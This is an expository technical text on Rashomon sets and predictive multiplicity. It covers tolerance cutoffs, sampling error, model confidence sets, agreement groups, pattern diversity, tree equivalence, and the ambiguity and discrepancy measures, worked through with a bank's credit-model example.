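In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) used a single cutoff for all model families. They trained 85 models from six families to predict Californian house prices and quality scores for red wines: linear models, polynomial models, kernel methods, tree ensembles, boosting and neural networks. Because both targets are numbers, they measured performance by mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and actual values). They kept a model if its error on the test data was at most 15% above the lowest.

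| Dataset | Lowest error | Cutoff | Models kept | Families kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.200 | 0.230 | 16 of 85 | boosting (16) |
| Wine Quality | 0.282 | 0.324 | 27 of 85 | tree ensembles (16), boosting (11) |

On the housing data, the set contained 16 models at every tolerance from about 10% to the chosen 15%. No linear model, kernel method or neural network met the cutoff on either dataset, so a cutoff can remove the variety of architectures that a study was meant to examine.

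No neural network passed the filter, so the study's results can't show whether one would have named the same top features as the boosted trees. The study applied metamorphic testing to two feature-attribution methods, SHAP and LIME. This kind of testing checks whether a system's outputs change as expected when its inputs change, which is useful when nobody knows the correct output. With SHAP, two models named different top features in only 10% of comparisons on the housing data and 12% on the wine data. With LIME, the figures were 3% and less than 1%. When SHAP's top features did differ, each model should have been more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was, but this failed in 76% of cases for housing and 66% for wine. The study suggests that such differences often come from the attribution method and not from the models.

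### Sampling error

Chance affects measured accuracy more when the test set is small. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, tested one group of networks, which averaged 86% accuracy, on 71 held-out samples and kept those within five points of the best. The standard error, which is the typical distance between measured and true accuracy, is:

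√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.86 × 0.14 / 71) ≈ 0.041

The standard error is about four points, almost as much as the tolerance. Each sample is worth 1.4 points, so a network passes if it makes at most three more mistakes than the best one. The researchers would need about 4,800 samples to bring the standard error down to half a point.

Some of this error affects all the models alike. If the held-out samples are unusually hard, every network's accuracy falls, but the differences between networks may barely change. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by comparing two models sample by sample. If b is the share of samples that only the first model gets right and c is the share that only the second gets right, the difference in accuracy is b − c, and its standard error is:

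√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

The bank's model A is 80% accurate and its model C is 78% accurate. If the bank had tested them on two separate groups of 1,000 applicants, the standard error of the difference would be 1.8 points, nearly as large as the 2-point gap. If it instead tests both on the same 1,000 applicants, and only A is correct for about 4% of them and only C for about 2%, the standard error falls to 0.8 points, and the gap is clearly larger than chance would usually produce.

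Pairing helps less when models make different mistakes. If A alone were right about 16% of applicants and C alone about 14%, the standard error would be 1.7 points. With two possible labels, A and C disagree on exactly these applicants, so the bank's comparisons are least precise for the pairs of models that disagree most.

Pairing also cannot make up for a very small test set. If one of the networks tested on 71 samples is right on four that a second network gets wrong, and wrong on one that the second gets right, their accuracies differ by 4.2 percentage points. A fair coin tossed five times would land on the same side at least four times in 37.5% of cases.

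The cutoff is also biased if the bank uses the same records to find the best model and to measure how far the others fall below it. The highest measured accuracy is usually partly due to luck. If 100 networks all had a true accuracy of 86% and made unrelated mistakes, the top one would typically score about 95% on 71 samples, so a tolerance of five points would put the cutoff at about 90%. Most of the networks would fall below it, although all 100 are equally accurate. Real networks trained on the same data share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller.

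The bank can correct this by choosing the best classifier on one set of records and then measuring all the classifiers, including the chosen one, on a second set. The later steps need their own data too, because the measured accuracies of the classifiers it keeps also tend to be too high. In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) train 19 neural forecasting architectures, keep the models whose validation error is within 5% of the lowest, and then measure how much the forecasts differ on separate test data.

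A few wrong labels do less damage. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if K of n samples change, every model in the old set is also in the new one if the tolerance increases by an amount proportional to K/n. If the bank corrects 10 of its 1,000 labels, each classifier's error rate changes by at most one percentage point, so the gap between its error rate and the best classifier's can grow by at most two points.

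### Replacing the margin with a test

Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, use a statistical test instead of a fixed margin. Their procedure works by elimination:

1. Start with every model in the pool.
2. Test whether the remaining models could all have the same expected loss, using the differences between their losses on each sample.
3. If the test rejects this, discard a model that performed poorly and return to step 2.
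4. If it doesn't, stop. The remaining models form the model confidence set.

With a 5% significance level and enough data, there is at least a 95% probability that the final set contains every model tied for best. More informative data produce a smaller set. When Hansen and colleagues compared inflation forecasts, they were left with relatively few models for a period of volatile inflation. A later, calmer period gave them much less information for telling the forecasts apart.

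Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, object that this procedure is extremely slow and tends to produce very wide sets. They test each model separately and split the data to avoid the winner's bias. To test C, the bank would use half of its records to find C's strongest rival, which might be A. It would then compare the two on the other half and discard C if C's loss exceeded A's by more than 1.645 standard errors. If that other half held the 1,000 applicants from the paired example, the gap would be 2.6 standard errors, so the bank would discard C.

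This guarantee is weaker than the one Hansen and colleagues aim for. If two models tie for best, each stays in the set with a probability of about 95%, but the probability that both stay can be as low as 90%. *Throwing Vines at the Wall* (2025), which applies confidence sets to the results of a random model search, uses the weaker guarantee because the stronger one may require unnecessarily large sets with many inferior models.

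C's removal also shows that a model confidence set differs from a Rashomon set. C is within five points of the best model, so it belongs to the Rashomon set, but the test removes it because it is probably not the best. As the amount of data grows, the confidence set shrinks to the best model or models, while the Rashomon set keeps every model within ε of the best. With very little data, the confidence set may include models that are much worse than ε allows.

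Albini and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The bank could then discard C only if it can conclude from the data that C trails A by more than five points. The bank could also widen its threshold. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) contains a theorem on how far to widen the loss threshold so that a finite sample recovers the Rashomon set for the whole population. The bank can roughly estimate the amount with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard inequality for averages. For 100 classifiers and 1,000 records, it would have to widen the threshold by about six points to be 95% sure of keeping every classifier that truly qualifies, and it would also keep many that don't.

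Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, instead construct two sets for linear regressions that add variables one at a time in a fixed order. With a stated level of confidence, the inner set contains only true members of the Rashomon set, and the outer set contains all of them. There is too little evidence to tell whether models that are only in the outer set belong to the Rashomon set. The method assumes normally distributed errors, so it would not apply directly to the bank's neural networks.

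### Choosing the measure of performance

Accuracy can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. In the most unbalanced of the nine credit datasets that Cavus used, the common label appears about 20 times as often as the rare one. A model that always predicted the common label would be about 95% accurate. If the best model were 99% accurate, a five-point tolerance would admit this useless model. Its AUC would be 0.5, so a filter based on AUC would normally remove it.

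Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a model is. If a bank predicts default when the probability is above 50%, a model that gives an applicant a 49% chance of default and one that gives 5% are both correct when the applicant repays. The Brier score distinguishes them. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for default and 0 for repayment. For this applicant, the two models score 0.240 and 0.0025, and lower is better. Filtering by Brier score therefore favours models whose probabilities are useful, for example for setting interest rates.

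A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 30% of the applicants to whom it gives a 30% chance of default will default. Calibration isn't enough as a filter on its own, because a model that gives every applicant the average default rate is well calibrated even though its predictions don't distinguish between applicants. The bank could instead require both good calibration and good accuracy.

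Cavus calibrates the models after filtering them. For each dataset, an AutoML system trained up to 20 models, and between 45% and 100% of them passed the 5% AUC filter. Three standard methods then adjusted the remaining models' predicted probabilities to match outcomes in a separate calibration sample. This reduced conflicts between the models' predictions when the models were poorly calibrated, but if they were already well calibrated, the adjustment could fit noise in the calibration sample, which would worsen calibration and increase conflicts.

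An AUC filter can miss such changes. Two of the three methods preserve the order in which a model ranks applicants, so they don't change its AUC. But they can still move an applicant's predicted risk from 52% to 48%, which changes the label from default to repayment. Cavus warns that someone could exploit this to influence a particular decision without affecting the overall performance figures.

### When several organisations judge the same models

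Even when the metric and tolerance stay the same, a model may pass at one bank and fail at another. This matters in federated learning, where several organisations, called clients, train a model together without sharing their records. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the updated version to a server, which combines the updates. Heilmann and colleagues define three kinds of Rashomon set for this setting and illustrate them with three clients. For each of two pairs of models, the table shows the difference in accuracy at each client, in percentage points. The tolerance is 0.2 points.

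| Client | Records | Models 1 and 2 | Models 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

- The global set uses an average weighted by the number of records. The average difference is 0.15 points for models 1 and 2, which belong together, and 0.45 points for models 2 and 3, which don't.
- The t-agreement set requires the difference to be within the tolerance for at least a share t of the clients. Models 1 and 2 pass at two clients out of three, so they belong together if t is at most 2/3. Models 2 and 3 pass only at client 2.
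- Individual sets let each client judge for itself. Client 2 accepts both pairs and client 3 accepts neither.

The global set can therefore include a model that works badly for one client. A high value of t prevents this but may leave the set empty. Heilmann and colleagues trained 400 candidate models for each setting and compared them with a baseline model. On a dataset of American incomes with 20 clients, the set was empty at t = 0.9 for every tolerance up to four points.

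An empty set does not prove that the clients' data are incompatible, although the paper interprets it that way. A suitable model may exist outside the pool, and small clients can reject a good model by chance. In the example, one record at a client with 500 records accounts for 0.2 points, which is the entire tolerance.

The "agreement" in t-agreement is between clients about a model's performance, not between models about a label.

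## Grouping the remaining models by their prediction for a sample

The bank can now group the remaining classifiers by the label they predict for a particular applicant. All of them stay in the Rashomon set, whichever label they predict.

### Agreement groups

For a sample x and a label c, the agreement group is:

G(x, c) = {f ∈ R(ε) : f(x) = c}

The group for label c contains every model in the Rashomon set R(ε) that predicts c for sample x. For a bank with a finite pool of models, R(ε) is the empirical Rashomon set, which contains only models from that pool.

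Suppose the bank trains a new pool of seven classifiers, A to G. The best has an accuracy of 0.90, so with a tolerance of ε = 0.03 the cutoff is 0.87. F and G fall below it, so the bank discards them. The other five predict labels for four applicants, where 1 means "will default" and 0 means "will repay".

| Model | Accuracy | Kept | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 | Applicant 3 | Applicant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
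| A | 0.90 | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.89 | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.89 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0.88 | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.87 | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0.84 | no | – | – | – | – |
| G | 0.79 | no | – | – | – | – |

Reading down each applicant's column gives the agreement groups:

| Applicant | Group predicting default | Group predicting repayment | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
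| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | none | 5/5 |
| 2 | A, B, C | D, E | 3/5 |
| 3 | C | A, B, D, E | 4/5 |
| 4 | A, B | C, D, E | 3/5 |

The groups change from one applicant to the next. C is in the majority for applicants 1, 2 and 4 but alone for applicant 3. If the bank uses A, its most accurate model, it will reject applicant 4, although three of the five accurate models predict that this person will repay.

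Grouping classifiers by label puts each one in exactly one group, because each gives an applicant exactly one label. But the groups don't show how confident each model is. A classifier that estimates a 51% risk of default is grouped with one that estimates 99% and separated from one that estimates 49%.

### Grouping by score

The bank could instead group the classifiers by predicted probability, counting two as agreeing if their scores are within some distance δ. Suppose δ is 0.05 and three classifiers give an applicant scores of 0.46, 0.50 and 0.54. The classifier at 0.50 agrees with both of the others, but those two are 0.08 apart and don't agree with each other. Agreement defined this way is not transitive, so it doesn't produce groups by itself.

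The bank would have to add a clustering rule, and different rules give different groups. If it groups classifiers connected by a chain of close scores, all three end up together. If it requires every pair in a group to be within δ, the classifier at 0.50 can join only one of its neighbours, and the choice between them is arbitrary based on the scores. Fixed bands, such as 0.40 to 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.60, avoid that choice but put scores of 0.499 and 0.501 in different groups.

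Models that predict a number have the same problem. Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, note that two classifiers agree when they predict the same class, but how close two numerical predictions must be to count as similar depends on the context. They measure the spread of forecasts of Brazilian electricity consumption by dividing the standard deviation of the models' predictions by their mean. This ratio was 0.04 for 2019 and reached 0.14 in May 2020. It needs no clustering rule, but it can't distinguish evenly spread forecasts from two tight groups that are far apart.

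### Agreement on one sample, some samples or a whole dataset

An agreement group concerns a single applicant, but researchers also look for the samples on which a particular pair of models agrees. In the example, A and C agree on applicants 1 and 2, A and D agree on 1 and 3, and C and D agree on 1 and 4. Apicella and colleagues compare feature attributions on subsets like these. Each pair has its own subset, so an average over many pairs combines results for different applicants. Easy cases are probably also overrepresented in these subsets, since accurate models tend to agree on them.

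Two models agree on a whole dataset if they have the same prediction pattern, meaning that they give the same label to every sample in it. The five models have three distinct patterns on the four applicants:

| Pattern | Models |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | A, B |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | C |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | D, E |

Models with the same pattern are in the same agreement group for every applicant in the dataset. Adding applicants can split a pattern group but never merge two groups. On applicant 1 alone, all five models have the same pattern. Adding applicant 2 separates D and E from the rest, adding applicant 3 separates C from A and B, and adding applicant 4 leaves the groups unchanged.

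A and B would eventually give different predictions if the bank compared them on more applicants. Their accuracies differ by one percentage point, so if the bank measured both on the same 1,000 held-out records, they must label at least 10 of those records differently. The same is true of D and E. The five models therefore have five different patterns of predictions over all 1,000 records. Because the number of patterns depends on the sample, a count means little unless the study also reports which samples it used.

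### Counting patterns and measuring their diversity

A family of linear models can contain infinitely many good models, but with two possible labels, n samples allow at most 2ⁿ patterns. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, use this to measure the size of a Rashomon set by its patterns on the training data. They define:

pattern Rashomon ratio = distinct patterns from models in the Rashomon set / distinct patterns from all models in the family

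There are 16 possible patterns of predictions for four applicants. If the bank's model family could produce all 16, and A to E were its whole Rashomon set, the ratio would be 3/16, or about 19%. The ordinary Rashomon ratio is based on the number of models instead of patterns, so A and B would be counted separately.

For linear models, Semenova and colleagues find the patterns without listing the models. For each sample, they first check whether any good model misclassifies it. If none does, the sample has the same predicted label in every pattern, so they can set it aside. They then build up patterns from the remaining samples and abandon any branch of the search that can only lead outside the Rashomon set. In their calculations, simpler model families had higher ratios, with the pattern ratio falling as linear models used more features and the ordinary ratio falling as decision trees grew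 deeper.

The ratio doesn't show how much the patterns differ. Three patterns could differ on a single applicant or on hundreds. Pattern diversity measures this:

pattern diversity = (1 / nΠ²) × the sum of H(p, q) over all ordered pairs of patterns

- n is the number of samples.
- Π is the number of distinct patterns.
- H(p, q) is the number of samples to which patterns p and q give different labels.

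In the example, any two different patterns disagree on two of the four applicants. The three patterns form nine ordered pairs, three of which pair a pattern with itself and add no disagreements. The other six add two each, so the diversity is (6 × 2) / (4 × 9) = 1/3.

Semenova and colleagues prove that a second formula gives the same result:

pattern diversity = (2/n) × the sum of aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) over all samples

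Here aᵢ is the share of patterns that label sample i correctly. Applicant 1 contributes nothing, because all the patterns agree. The other three each contribute 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, so the formula again gives 1/3. A sample contributes most when half of the patterns label it correctly. Both formulas count each pattern once, however many models produce it.

### How label noise affects patterns

Label noise means that some recorded labels are wrong or depend on chance. Semenova and colleagues argue that it tends to increase pattern diversity. If the best model makes very few errors, the others have few ways to differ from it without leaving the set. With L as the best model's loss, they prove that:

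pattern diversity ≤ 2(L + ε)(1 − L − ε) + 2ε

At a tolerance of 0.03, the limit is 0.29 if the best model's loss is 0.10, and 0.47 if it is 0.26. The limit applies to the full dataset the bank used to measure the losses, so the figure for a handful of applicants can be higher. Random errors in the labels generally raise the best achievable loss, which raises the limit.

A higher limit doesn't guarantee higher diversity, so Semenova and colleagues also ran an experiment on 12 datasets. They flipped up to 25% of the labels at random, with 25 draws at each noise level, and used TreeFARMS to recompute the set of good trees of depth four each time. On average, the numbers of trees and patterns both increased with noise. Diversity also tended to rise for most datasets, but it stayed about the same for the FICO loan data and for Bar, a dataset on whether customers accept a coupon for a bar. They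 think this is probably because those two datasets were already noisy.

The theory is incomplete because Semenova and colleagues have no lower bound on diversity. The experiment also made every label equally likely to flip, whereas a bank's labeling errors may be concentrated in one type of loan. Still, a bank with noisy default labels should expect its accurate models to disagree about more applicants.

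### Trees that always give the same answer

Many trees in a Rashomon set differ only in how they are written. One tree might check whether an applicant's unpaid balance is above $5,000 and then whether the applicant has more than three recent inquiries, predicting default only if both conditions are true. A tree that checks the same conditions in the opposite order gives every possible applicant the same label as the first tree.

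McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, counted how many different classifiers remained after they removed such duplicates:

| Dataset | Trees in the Rashomon set | Different classifiers | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 2,135 | 17% |
| Coupon | 666 | 55 | 8% |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 1,409 | 20% |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 4,657 | 19% |

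In *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) call two trees decision equivalent if they give the same prediction for every possible input, including inputs unlike any in the data. Equivalent trees have the same pattern on any dataset, but trees with the same pattern on one dataset may not be equivalent. Suppose two trees differ only in their predictions for applicants under 21 with large balances, and the bank has no such applicants in its records. The trees have the same pattern but aren't equivalent. If the bank kept only one of them, it wouldn't find out that their predictions for such applicants differ.

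Testing for equivalence takes more work than comparing patterns. The 2025 study reduced each tree to a simplified logical formula and compared the formulas. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) shows that this method can take exponential time and can give wrong answers if two conditions don't hold.

The 2026 algorithm goes through the trees one at a time and builds a list of test inputs. If no kept tree gives the same labels as the new tree on this list, the new tree must be different, so the algorithm keeps it. If a kept tree does give the same labels, the algorithm compares the two trees exactly. It drops the new tree if it is a duplicate. Otherwise, it keeps the new tree and adds an input on which the two differ to the list. Each tree needs at most one exact comparison, and every kept tree ends up with its own pattern of labels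 on the list. McTavish and colleagues report that the algorithm is several orders of magnitude faster than earlier work.

### One vote per pattern

The active-learning method described earlier, which has people label the samples that good models disagree about, stops a pattern from gaining extra votes just because many trees produce it. The method is known as UNREAL, short for Unique Rashomon Ensembled Active Learning, and works as follows:

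1. Use TreeFARMS to find every good tree for the samples that already have labels.
2. Record the labels that each tree predicts for all the unlabelled samples.
3. Group the trees that have identical patterns, and keep one arbitrary tree from each group.
4. Let these trees vote on every unlabelled sample, and ask a person to label the one with the most evenly split vote.
5. Add that sample to the training data and start again.

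When all five models vote on applicant 3, four predict repayment, so the majority share is 4/5. Step 3 lowers this share to 2/3 by giving each of the three patterns one vote. For applicants 2 and 4, the majority share rises from 3/5 to 2/3. The bank would therefore ask for applicant 2's or 4's label before applicant 3's if all five models voted, but the three applicants tie when each pattern gets one vote.

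Removing duplicates can reverse a majority. If three models with the same pattern predict default, and two models with patterns different from that one and from each other predict repayment, the vote changes from 3–2 for default to 2–1 for repayment.

UNREAL's developers tested it on five small datasets, two of which they cut to 200 records to save computing time. They compared it with a random forest that voted on which samples to label, and with choosing samples at random. UNREAL predicted better than the random forest, by up to 20% on MONK-1, a dataset whose labels follow a fixed logical rule. But a version that let every accurate tree vote, including duplicates, sometimes did slightly better. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from excluding inaccurate trees, and removing duplicates mainly makes the group of voters smaller. The developers suggest that keeping duplicates may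 help because it gives extra votes to complex patterns, which more trees can produce.

Grouping can make the set much smaller. As more samples received labels, the number of patterns fell towards one, while duplicate trees usually kept increasing. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick, 2026) reports only 347 patterns among 5,497 good trees for FICO's home-equity loan data.

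In *REALITrees*, a later study by an overlapping team, Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026) object that keeping one tree per pattern discards information about how many good trees support that pattern. They keep every tree and weight each in proportion to exp(−β × objective). The objective combines errors and size, as in TreeFARMS, and β controls how strongly the weights favour the best trees. The table applies this weighting to the bank's models, with β = 100 and the error rate as the objective, and gives the share of the vote for default under each rule.

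| Applicant | One vote per model | One vote per pattern | Weighted by performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 67% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 33% | 19% |
| 4 | 40% | 33% | 71% |

Weighting reverses the result for applicant 4, because A, the most accurate model, has more weight than C, D and E combined. At this β, A's vote counts almost three times as much as B's because A is one percentage point more accurate. On a small test set, chance alone could produce that difference in accuracy.

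On 20 datasets, this approach typically needed less than half as many labels as random sampling to reach the same accuracy levels, whether the trees had weighted or equal votes. Nguyen and colleagues didn't include one vote per pattern in the comparison, so the results don't settle their objection. (They also reuse the name UNREAL for the equal-vote version, which is a different method from the one above.) Their objection is weakest for trees that differ only in the order of their splits, since the number of possible orders isn't evidence that the rule is right.

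### Grouping by explanation

Models can also be similar in the features they use, whatever labels they predict. Zuin and Veloso group them this way to build what they call a Rashomon ensemble:

1. Train many models, each on a random subset of the features.
2. Keep those whose loss is within ε of a reference model's.
3. Use SHAP to give each remaining model a list of attributions, one per feature.
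4. Cluster the models with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest of k centres. Choose k by the silhouette score, which is high when clusters are compact and far apart.
5. Take the model closest to the centre of each cluster. Give it further features if they improve the ensemble and the model stays in its cluster.
6. Combine the chosen models by a vote, or train another model to combine their outputs.

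Zuin and Veloso sampled 100,000 decision trees for each of nine datasets and compared the ensemble with eight other methods. The table gives the AUC for the ensemble and for the best of the other methods.

| Dataset | Share of trees kept | Rashomon ensemble | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck failures | 12.4% | 0.911 | 0.888 |
| Hospital readmission | 17.4% | 0.618 | 0.619 |
| Heart disease | 50.3% | 0.839 | 0.834 |
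| Nursery applications | 83.2% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Breast cancer | 21.5% | 0.974 | 0.975 |
| Wine quality | 8.9% | 0.805 | 0.804 |
| Telescope signals | 19.4% | 0.848 | 0.897 |
| MADELON (artificial data) | under 0.5% | 0.746 | 0.852 |
| Speed dating | under 0.5% | 0.632 | 0.801 |

These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that Rashomon ensembles consistently beat leading methods when the Rashomon set is large enough. The ensemble has a clear lead only on truck failures, and it clearly loses on telescope signals even though 19.4% of the trees passed. But the comparison is demanding, because no single rival was the best on every dataset. On the last two datasets, so few trees passed that the clusters offered little variety, and Zuin and Veloso attribute the poor results to this.

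They also used the telescope data to test whether the clusters matter. Ensembles of models picked at random from the whole set performed worse than the original ensemble. When they instead picked models at random within each cluster, the ensembles' predictions and attributions stayed close to the original's. Clustering by explanation therefore helped on that dataset, although the finished ensemble still performed worse than another method.

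Explanation groups can also show experts the different patterns that accurate models rely on. Zuin and Veloso grouped models that predicted surface defects for a steel manufacturer. Metallurgists rejected some of the patterns, including one that required so much carbon that the product would no longer be the intended type of steel. The manufacturer turned the most relevant remaining patterns into production rules, and the rate of one type of defect reportedly fell from 49% to 3%, though other changes at the plant may have contributed.

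Two further tests used ensembles trained on data from patients at one hospital or department and applied to patients from another. The ensembles were close to 100% accurate for patients on whom their members agreed, but little better than guessing for patients on whom their members were almost evenly split.

Grouping models by explanation doesn't necessarily produce the same groups as grouping them by prediction. Zuin and Veloso found models with similar SHAP values but contrasting predictions, and others with contrasting SHAP values but similar predictions. Suppose models A and D rely mostly on unpaid balances, while B, C and E rely mostly on recent inquiries. Grouping by explanation puts A with D, although they give opposite labels to applicants 2 and 4, and separates A from B, although they agree on all four applicants. If the bank then chose A and B to represent the two groups, the models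 in its ensemble would agree on every applicant, and the bank would not see that its accurate models disagree about three of the four.

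## Measuring how much accurate models agree

A set of 100 accurate classifiers gives the bank 100 labels for every applicant. Researchers summarize the agreement among those labels as a single number in several ways, and the results can differ widely for the same models. High accuracy alone guarantees some agreement, so a raw agreement rate means little without a baseline.

### What accuracy alone implies

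When there are two possible labels, two classifiers disagree about a sample exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and w is the share of samples that both get wrong, then:

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2w

Agreement is lowest when the models never make the same mistake, so that w is zero. It is highest when the less accurate model repeats all of the other's mistakes, so that w equals the smaller error rate. This gives two limits:

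1 − e₁ − e₂ ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |e₁ − e₂|

Two binary classifiers that are each 90% accurate must agree on at least 80% of samples, and they could agree on all of them. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of samples and both wrong on 1%, so chance alone would produce an agreement rate of 82%.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, extend the lower limit to a pool of any size. If r of K models misclassify a sample, then r(K − r) pairs disagree about it, because each wrong model disagrees with each right one. Total disagreement is highest when the mistakes fall as evenly as possible across the samples, which gives:

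average pairwise agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1) / 2]

- μ is the average number of models that misclassify a sample, which is K times the average error rate.
- δ is the fractional part of μ. If μ is 2.57, δ is 0.57.

With two models, this reduces to 1 − e₁ − e₂. If every model is 90% accurate, the floor is 80% for pools of up to ten models and 81.8% for a pool of 100. The floor is higher for the larger pool because more than ten such models can't all make their mistakes on different samples. The bank's five accurate models, A to E, have an average error rate of 11.4%, so their floor is 77.2%.

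### Correcting for chance

Error consistency measures how far two models' agreement exceeds the chance level. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for comparing two raters, to the models' mistakes:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The observed value is the share of samples on which the models are both right or both wrong. The expected value is what that share would be if their mistakes were independent, which is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) for models with accuracies a₁ and a₂. A result of 1 means the models make mistakes on exactly the same samples, 0 means their mistakes overlap as much as they would by chance, and a negative number means they overlap less.

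The same agreement rate can lead to very different results. The table shows pairs of models that all agree on 82% of samples:

| Accuracy of both models | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Error consistency at 82% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 82% | 0.00 |
| 80% | 60% | 68% | 0.44 |
| 60% | 20% | 52% | 0.63 |

A positive result doesn't show that two models work in the same way. Some applicants are hard to predict, such as a borrower with an excellent record who defaults after an accident, and almost any accurate model will misjudge them. The chance level doesn't account for this because it is calculated as if every applicant were equally hard to predict.

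Two models with different accuracies also can't have an error consistency of 1. A is 90% accurate and E is 87% accurate, so their error consistency can't exceed 0.85, even if E repeats all of A's mistakes. With three or more labels, two models that are both wrong count as consistent even if they predict different labels. The bank can calculate error consistency only for applicants whose outcomes it already knows, but once it has chosen its set of models, it can calculate the measures below without the correct labels.

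### Counting conflicting labels

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, compare every model in the set with a baseline, normally the model that the developer would deploy. They define two measures:

- **Ambiguity** is the share of samples for which at least one model in the set contradicts the baseline.
- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced the baseline with one other model from the set.

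Pairwise disagreement for one sample is the share of all pairs of models that predict different labels for it, so it needs no baseline. The table shows these measures for the labels that models A to E gave the four applicants, with A as the baseline where one is needed.

| Applicant | Models that contradict A | Pairs that disagree | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 of 10 | 0 |
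| 2 | D, E | 6 of 10 | 0.6 |
| 3 | C | 4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| 4 | C, D, E | 6 of 10 | 0.6 |

At least one model contradicts A about each of applicants 2, 3 and 4, so ambiguity is 3/4. No model contradicts A about more than two applicants (C contradicts it about 3 and 4, and D and E about 2 and 4), so discrepancy is 1/2. Average pairwise disagreement is 0.4, so two models picked at random agree about 60% of the time. This is below the 77.2% floor because the floor applies to the held-out records as a whole, and the models disagree unusually often about these four applicants.

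Marx and colleagues illustrate the gap between ambiguity and discrepancy with 100 records that have two yes-or-no features. The correct label is positive when exactly one feature is present, a rule that no linear classifier can reproduce. Four linear classifiers tie for best, and each misclassifies a different quarter of the records. Any two disagree on 50 records, so discrepancy is 50%. But on every record, one classifier is wrong and the other three are right, so ambiguity is 100%.

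Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy can't exceed 2e + ε, where e is the baseline's error rate and ε is the tolerance. If the bank uses A and a tolerance of 0.03, switching to another accurate model can change at most 23% of predictions on the held-out records. Ambiguity can be much higher, because different models can change different predictions.

Ambiguity is useful for finding everyone whose result depends on the choice of model, but it counts a person the same whether one model differs from the rest or the models split evenly. Pairwise disagreement separates those cases, but it can be close to zero when few models differ. If one model in 100 would approve an applicant whom the other 99 reject, pairwise disagreement for that applicant is only 0.02. Discrepancy describes the effect of a switch to another model that the bank could actually make, but it doesn't show how many other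 people a different switch would affect.

If the set is fixed, ambiguity is the same whichever of its models is the baseline. This is because some model contradicts the baseline on a case exactly when at least two models in the set disagree on that case. The bank would therefore get an ambiguity of 3/4 with any of its five models as the baseline. A new baseline changes ambiguity only if it also changes which models are in the set, for example because the bank measures the tolerance from the baseline's loss. Discrepancy can change even when the set stays the same.

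Some later papers give the same names different meanings. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, for example, defines discrepancy as the share of models that contradict a reference prediction for one sample. If the reference is the majority label, applicant 2 has a discrepancy of 2/5.

### What happens as the set grows

Ambiguity cannot fall when the bank adds models to an existing set, because one contradiction makes an applicant ambiguous, whatever later models predict. Average pairwise disagreement can fall, because a new model may match the majority's predictions.

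If the bank adds a sixth accurate model that gives these four applicants the same labels as A, pairwise disagreement falls from 0.6 to 0.53 for applicant 2 and from 0.4 to 0.33 for applicant 3, and stays at 0.6 for applicant 4. The average drops from 0.40 to 0.37, while ambiguity stays at 75%. If the new model instead predicted repayment for applicant 1, ambiguity would rise to 100%.

This assumes that the cutoff stays the same. If the new model is more accurate than A and the bank measures its tolerance from the best model, the cutoff tightens. The bank may then have to remove the only model whose prediction for some applicant differed from the others', and ambiguity could fall.

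Ambiguity figures from studies with different numbers of models therefore aren't directly comparable. Average pairwise disagreement doesn't automatically grow as models are added, but it depends on which kinds of model are most common in the pool.

### Early figures from American criminal records

Marx and colleagues calculated ambiguity and discrepancy exactly for linear classifiers that predict reoffending. They used integer programming, an optimisation method that can prove a solution is the best possible. To calculate discrepancy, the solver finds the classifier within the tolerance that agrees least often with the baseline. To calculate ambiguity, it fits, for each training record, the most accurate classifier that gives the record the opposite label to the baseline's. The record is ambiguous if that classifier is within the tolerance. These fits work for any tolerance, since only the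 cutoff changes. If the solver runs out of time, it still provides upper and lower limits.

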